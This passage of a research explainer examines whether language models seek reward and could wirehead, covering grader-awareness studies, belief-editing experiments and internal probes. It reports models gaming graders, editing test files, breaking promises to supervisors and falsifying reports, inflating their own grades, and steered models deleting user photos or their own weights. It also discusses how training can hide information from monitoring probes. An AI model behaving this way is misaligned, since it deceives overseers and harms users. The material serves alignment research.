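Reward can't distinguish between these three, so which one results depends on what else training favours. One general goal may take fewer parameters than a kludge of narrow habits, and it copes better with unfamiliar tasks, but the habits are faster to apply. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, so scheming is more likely if training selects goals more or less at random. Redwood Research replies that a schemer also needs a rule to seek reward only while that serves its long-term goal. Training never exercises this rule, so the model may lose it and become a reward-seeker. Intended motives may also survive, because pretraining can make them prominent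 and real training never fully optimises behaviour.

A value signal would be useful to all four models, since each needs an estimate of whether its code is likely to pass. Only the 5 faulty problems, where correct code isn't rewarded, could show whether the signal tracks correctness or reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a case that would be easy to mistake for reward-seeking. If a well-meaning model loses reward for refusing to copy in the tests' expected outputs, training might change its beliefs but not its motives, so that it now thinks the developers want copied outputs. It would then hack the tests because it thinks that is what they want. Telling it plainly that they don't want this should stop it.

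The framework's supporters acknowledge that it has gaps. The outcome of training may depend heavily on the order of events. For example, a model penalised early for one kind of hack might never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), says that the original left out how a model's own reflection might change its motives. Many of the considerations conflict, so settling the argument will probably require evidence from trained models.

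### Signs that models represent their graders

Models used to stumble on reward hacks by trying things at random. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them and then deliberately take unwanted actions to score well. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, give examples from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. In one, the user asks for an odd number, but the prompt also contains data showing that a grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to disregard the user.

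On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of the model saved during this run mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They therefore took at least some of those actions without mentioning a grader, so reading a model's written reasoning will miss cases.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic described how it looked for awareness of graders that the models didn't express. Its main tool was a natural language autoencoder, a network that translates activations into short descriptions. Researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, and another Claude model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. They called the awareness "nominal" if the model only registered that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if it considered how the grader would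 interpret its actions.

Both kinds were more common in training environments where Anthropic saw a high risk that a model could exploit the grader, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial summary of the card, reports that in those environments about 24% of episodes showed some hidden awareness and about 6% showed the exploitative kind. Awareness, mostly the nominal kind, grew during training. The analysis used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

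The autoencoder can invent such descriptions, so the researchers compared them with a simpler measure. They took the activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and subtracted them from the activations for longer versions, such as one saying that a language model will grade the code's style. Transcripts that the autoencoder flagged also matched the resulting directions better than other transcripts did. This agreement makes it less likely that the descriptions are entirely invented, although both methods could be responding to tasks that merely look like graded exercises. Sparse autoencoders didn't find the concept of a grader. Anthropic suggests that the concept may be too complex for their features or that the method for interpreting the features was inadequate. A similar failure in another model would therefore be weak evidence that it had no representation of a grader.

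When the researchers then inhibited the grader-related activity, the effects were mostly superficial. The model showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that the graders encouraged, and misbehaviour didn't increase dramatically. Højmark and colleagues add that steering against the grader representation lowered the reward the model earned in training. A representation of the grader therefore seems to affect what the model does, which is more than any study of the value axis has shown about reward. But the model may only be adapting to its audience, as people do when they know who will read their work. To show reward-seeking, an experimenter has to change what the grader rewards and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

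### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest way to test whether a model seeks reward would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues found models that sided with the user because they predicted that graders would reward it. A model that seeks reward can therefore appear not to seek it on this test.

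Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead. For each belief, they wrote about 4,600 invented documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, and fine-tuned the model on them. In these documents, they described what a grader or other authority prefers and avoided showing how AI models behave, since the model might have imitated that behavior.

A first attempt used one authority at a time and failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model's documents stated that EU law favoured a certain coding style, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model loyal to users could follow a grader because it takes the grader's preferences as a clue to what users want.

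The main experiments therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite, ¬f. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader f, users ¬f) − logit R(grader ¬f, users f)

where logit R = log[R / (1 − R)]. A model that ignores both preferences scores about zero, one that follows the grader scores above zero, and one that follows the users scores below zero. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

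The researchers also used the method to study honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise at an early and a late stage of the o3 run.

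| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. In one selected transcript, the late model wrote that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure and that the unit tests would fail if it kept its promise. It then broke the promise.

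The results for coding style help rule out a general change in how the model reacts to new information. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew during training relative to that of users, leadership and EU law, while the influence of those three relative to each other changed comparatively little. If later versions had just remembered the documents better, every comparison should have become more one-sided. The trend was clear on short Python problems and in the promise task, but mixed on some of the other tasks.

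Researchers can also test a method on a model in which they have planted an objective, scoring it by whether it finds that objective. This is impossible with an ordinary model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used similar documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and it then behaved accordingly. Højmark and colleagues later trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it suggested that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. This was counted as an error, but it may have been partly right, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well.

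Redwood Research supplied a harder case: two models that had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by editing the test files. Neither had been trained to follow a grader's coding preferences, but the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists still rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the gpt-oss model and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to hack seems to have made the gpt-oss model much more responsive to graders in general.

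This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model choose according to what it thinks a grader rewards. It comes from a single production run and from model versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how common the tendency is in released models. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

It also does not refute Turner, who defines a "reward optimizer" more narrowly, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. In the promise task, breaking the promise brings both the reward and a finished task, so the task does not test this preference. Turner also expected capable agents to develop a weaker concern for reward alongside their main goals.

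### Tracing the effect through the network

These experiments changed beliefs and measured behaviour, so they don't show whether a value signal contributed to that behaviour. A model could have learned to obey graders out of habit, without estimating a score. An experiment on one set of weights could distinguish these two possibilities.

1. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on documents about many invented graders. Among them, Velt gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks and Marn to code with double ones.
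2. Every prompt contains the same request from a user, who wants double quotation marks, and lists both styles as options. Only the grader's name differs, in a line of technical data. The experimenter measures how likely the model is to open its first string with a single mark.
3. Using the other graders, so that the names Velt and Marn play no part, the experimenter finds the direction that separates "prefers single" from "prefers double". Copying the activity along it from a Velt prompt into a Marn prompt tests whether this representation affects the choice.
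4. The experimenter runs the Velt prompt again, but holds the value signal for each option at the level it had in the Marn prompt.

| What guides the choice | Marn | Velt | Velt, with the value signal held at its Marn level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Double | Double | Double |
| A habit of obeying graders | Double | Single | Single |
| The expected score | Double | Single | Double |

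The last row is the only one in which the value signal is part of what makes the model seek reward. If the signal is the same for both graders before any edits, it isn't an estimate of the grader's score and may just reflect confidence that the code will work. With each edit in place, the experimenter should also ask the model which style the user wants and which the grader prefers. The answer about the user should never change, while the answer about the grader should change in step 3 but not in step 4. If it does change in step 4, the edit to the value signal has also altered the model's knowledge of the grader.

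Mallen and Shlegeris suggest a way to put a number on the influence of any such pattern, which is to remove it and measure how far the probabilities of the model's actions move:

influence = Σ p(after) log[p(after) / p(before)]

If removing the grader representation lowers the chance of single marks from 0.9 to 0.5, its influence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Removing the model's memory of the user's request could give the same number, so the measure is informative only after other experiments have shown what the removed pattern represents.

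Even a result in the last row would not show whether the model seeks the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. One proposal is an "honest test", in which developers openly offer a high reward for doing something useless and explain that they will retrain any model that accepts. A model that seeks only reward in the current episode should accept. One that aims to keep its influence after training should decline, and so should one that aims to do useful work.

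Redwood Research warns that a model may not believe the offer, and that training against models that accept could teach them to distrust it. A value signal that passed the quotation-mark experiment would help show whether the model believed the offer. If the signal rose for the useless action, the model probably did, and a refusal would then be better evidence that the model was seeking something other than the score.

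## Could a model wirehead on its own value signal?

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it compulsively. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rats even forgot to eat and sleep.

Schultz recalls that the rats' attraction to the lever led to the idea that the brain has "pleasure centres". But wanting and liking can diverge, so the current may have made the lever irresistible without giving the rats much pleasure. Something milder may happen in people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used AI models that sought a relationship with them. Over four weeks, people's desire to continue diverged from how engaging or pleasurable they found the experience.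 Repeatedly choosing a stimulus is therefore weak evidence of enjoying it.

Computer scientists use "wireheading" for an agent that manipulates its reward signal instead of doing its task. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", which lets an agent control its observations. A cleaning robot with such a box could show itself pictures of a clean room. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, and distinguish it from tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so a capable enough agent could use it to rewrite its score.

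### Two ways to judge a future

Everitt and colleagues write R(S; Θ) for the reward that a reward function with settings Θ gives to a state S. The settings can change over time. At step k, a standard agent maximises the signal it will receive under whatever settings are then in force:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

Another kind of agent judges every future state by its present settings:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

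Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2007, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls it an "elegant solution" to wireheading.

Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each diamond it delivers, can deliver one per step and has ten steps left. Instead of delivering a diamond on the first step, it could rewrite its reward function to give it 10 points per step for doing nothing.

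| How the robot judges the future | Deliver ten diamonds | Rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| By the signal it will receive | 10 | 90 |
| By its present values, expecting to stop work after the rewrite | 10 | 0 |
| By its present values, as if it would keep working after the rewrite | 10 | 9 |

Only the robot that maximises its future signal takes over the reward function. The others would lose at least one diamond by doing so.

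Judging by present values doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. In a grid world designed by Everitt and colleagues, the reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks instead of the intended diamonds, and visiting the user would correct it. A robot that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A robot that plans as if its goals would never change has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

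Each robot in the table has a value signal, which is its estimate of the total for each plan, so finding such a signal can't show that a system would wirehead. The signal is more revealing when the robot considers the rewrite, because it is then 90 in one robot and 0 or 9 in the others.

### What a deployed language model would need

A deployed model with fixed weights has no reward function to take over. If its activation along the value axis doubled, no training process would use the increase to adjust the weights, and the next conversation would start from the same network. The raised signal would change only the current computation, whereas a laser pulse to a rat's dopamine neurons can change what the rat learns.

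To wirehead, a model would therefore need to have the signal itself as a goal and choose actions because they raise it. It would also need a way to raise the signal, which may not be hard to find because the model's own words become part of its context. If the signal responds to tone, for example, the model might raise it by writing that everything is going very well, and an observer would notice only that the text was unusually cheerful.

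Even for a system that keeps learning, raising a value estimate is less effective than raising the reward. Suppose a TD learner's estimate is 5 all along a route with no rewards, but something raises it to 8 at one spot. With γ at 1, the TD error is +3 when the learner reaches the spot and −3 when it leaves, and the negative error teaches it to lower its estimate there. A false reward of 3 points would not produce this correction.

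### Models that can steer themselves

Researchers have begun to test whether models act on their internal states. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations on passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as distress and dread. They then had the model, without steering, "visit" two zones with meaningless names and write about each six times.

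Berg and Kaiser next ran the finished text through the model again, adding the vector only at the parts about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose where to continue. The text was the same in every condition, so the only difference was in the cache, which stores the results of earlier computation for use at later tokens. In five of seven models, positive steering clearly made the model favour that zone and negative steering made it favour the other.

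This shows that a hidden state can influence choice, but the model may not have been seeking that state. When the text described visits by a person called Maya, steering those passages moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits (99% to 108% of the original effect in three models). The steering also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone. It seems to have made the place look good for anyone. If the model had been seeking to return to the state, steering its own visits should have had a much larger effect than steering Maya's.

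A further experiment gave OLMo-2-32B something closer to the rats' lever. The model first wrote with the steering vector applied, which was described to it only as an "adjustment". It then got one tool to apply the adjustment to its next reply and another to clear it. Each condition had 200 conversations.

| What the model did | Negative steering | Positive steering | Random direction | No steering |
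|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared the adjustment (share of turns) | 35% | 4–5% | 7% | – |
| Applied it when free of it (share of conversations) | – | 13.5% | 6.5% | 10% |

The model often removed the negative state but showed no clear tendency to seek the positive one. The difference between 13.5% and 10% could easily be chance, although with samples of this size the true increase could be nearly 10 points. Removing the negative adjustment isn't necessarily relief-seeking, because a model that detects that its replies have turned bleak after an unexplained change may reasonably treat the change as a fault. Random directions are an imperfect control for this because they may not spoil the text as noticeably. A better control would be a vector that makes the writing just as odd without making it bleak.

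Other results make relief-seeking look less general. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 models along a direction associated with pain. The steered models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. They did this even when the button offered nothing in return. Given a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering disrupts harm avoidance more than it prompts escape.

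A hackathon team at the UK AI Security Institute gave two Qwen3 models 40 steering vectors to choose from, with names such as "blissful", "focused" and "melancholic". When left to explore, both models most often picked "creative", "focused" and "curious". The smaller model picked negative vectors about three times as often when the steering was real as when it was a placebo, the opposite of what wireheading predicts. Neither model used the vectors unprompted during ordinary tasks. When a simulated user kept rejecting its work, the smaller model used them in up to 68% of runs, sometimes choosing "dumbed_down". The experiments took two or three days and the team describes them as rough, but they suggest that frustration influences use of the vectors more than any steady preference for good states does.

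### Images optimised to please a model

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety adjusted the pixels of an image to make a model prefer it as strongly as possible. The resulting images look like coloured static to people, but the models describe kittens, pandas and smiling faces. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, reports that the images ranked above at least 97% of the text descriptions they were compared with, which included "cancer is cured".

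The images raised the models' happiness ratings from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and hardly changed their performance on standard tests.

The researchers then let models choose among four unlabelled options. One led to the optimised images, two to pleasant and unpleasant natural images, and one to images optimised to be disliked. After trying each option once, the models chose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the optimised images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The Center describes this as "strong and repetitive drug-seeking behavior".

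The evidence doesn't fully support that description. The researchers had optimised the images to win comparisons, so the result mainly shows that the models' preferences carry over from comparisons to repeated choices. The images also resemble the delusion box more than the electrode, since a model that likes kittens may choose static because it sees kittens there. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the images are computer-made static with no kittens in them. If the model believed this, it should stop choosing the images if it wanted kittens, but keep choosing them if it wanted their effect on its internal state.

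Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models promised more exposure to the images also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. According to the guide, the images' effect on unsafe compliance was usually no more than 10 percentage points, and mostly below 5. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it is unclear whether such systems express feelings of their own or play the character of a helpful assistant who would feel this way. A model playing a character who craves the images could make the same choices without having any internal signal as its goal.

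### When a model's own judgement is the reward

In training, the optimiser adjusts the model's weights towards whatever raises the score, so the model doesn't have to want a high signal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. A control condition had no self-grading.

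The effect was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. The control model's accuracy reached about 0.20.

Africa and Ting give a short proof of why the optimum is to claim a perfect grade in every round. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per round, a perfect self-grade always earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Claiming 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while grading honestly once and claiming 1 afterwards is worth at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2.

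Two of the conditions differ only in whether the grade counts as reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of that link. The summarisers overrated themselves by 0.92 when the grade counted and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so the link to reward explains less than half of the inflation. The results also don't show that the models wanted high grades, since a habit of writing "1" would inflate them too. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of answers right.

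An internal signal can also serve as the reward. Xu and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from internal feedback, which trains models on such signals without any outside reward. Suppose every question has two possible answers. A model gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the more probable answer is right on 70% of questions. If the reward is the probability the model gives to the answer it picks, training will push the model to always pick the more probable answer.

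| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the chosen answer | 0.52 | 1 |
| Right answers | 54% | 70% |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to which answers are right | 0.69 | 0.5 |

The model's answers improve because it stops choosing those it assigns lower probability. But its confidence can no longer be used to find mistakes, and more training of this kind can't correct them. If its most probable answers had been right on only 40% of questions, its confidence would still have risen to 1 while accuracy fell from 48% to 40%.

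Selecting answers by an internal signal, without changing the weights, is less risky. The search guided by the dopamine probe did this, and it improved the model's answers.

Selecting the paragraph with the highest reading tends to make the signal overstate its quality. Suppose each reading is the sum of a paragraph's quality and some unrelated noise, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest of four readings raises the reading by 1.46 on average but the quality by only 0.73. The choice still helps, but half of the apparent gain is noise. Training can do more harm, because it can change the weights to produce more of the noise that raises the reading.

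### Monitoring a signal that training pushes on

Developers could use a value signal to detect when a model is struggling and may be about to cut corners. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend monitoring functional welfare for this purpose, but they also recommend training models to keep it within a safe range. The two aims can conflict. Training might improve the reading by helping the model cope with failure, but it might also do so by moving the information where the probe can't detect it, or by stopping the model from noticing failure at all.

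The closest evidence comes from the researchers' attempts to make Gemma 3 27B less frustrated, although none of these used a probe's reading as the training target. They trained three versions of the model on its own correct maths solutions, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. Two of these also practised finding and fixing planted errors. They trained a fourth to adopt a joyful persona and a fifth on invented documents that put failure in a better light. They then showed every version the same conversations, in which a user had rejected the model's work seven times.

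| Training | Frustration probe (standard deviations) | Rule-breaking (percentage points) | Repairing faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error-fixing | −0.42 | −18.5 | Slightly better |
| Neutral solutions and error-fixing | −0.31 | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −0.32 | −11.7 | Slightly worse |
| Joyful persona | −0.66 | −29.2 | Worse |
| Documents about failure | −1.07 | −39.1 | Much worse |

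The two kinds of training that lowered the probe's reading most also did the most damage to the model's ability to repair its reasoning. The version with the joyful persona caught 24.5% of planted errors, while the original model caught 40.5%. This fits the worry that a calmer reading may mean the model registers its mistakes less well. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* warns that raising functional welfare tends to trade off against preserving a model's sense of success and failure. It considers training on synthetic documents the most promising method, but that method did the most damage here.

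Some evidence also counts against the worry. Probe readings and rule-breaking fell together on identical conversations, so the training changed the models' behavior as well as what the probe detected. Practice at fixing errors also seems to have protected the models' ability to correct themselves. But the models broke fewer rules after neutral conversations too, so they may just have become more obedient. All the results come from one model, and the persona and document versions were each trained only once.

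A more direct test would use two value probes, each predicting which answers are right. It would reward a model for a good reading on the first probe, then train the second on the altered model and compare the two.

| What the training did | Right answers | Old probe's AUC | New probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the work | More | About the same | About the same |
| Moved the information elsewhere | No change | Lower | About the same |
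| Made the model lose track of its success | No change or fewer | Lower | Lower |

Developers can reduce the risk by never training on the readout they use for monitoring. That may not be enough, since all five kinds of training shifted the frustration probe without using it as a target. Developers would also have to keep checking the readout against the correctness of the model's work.
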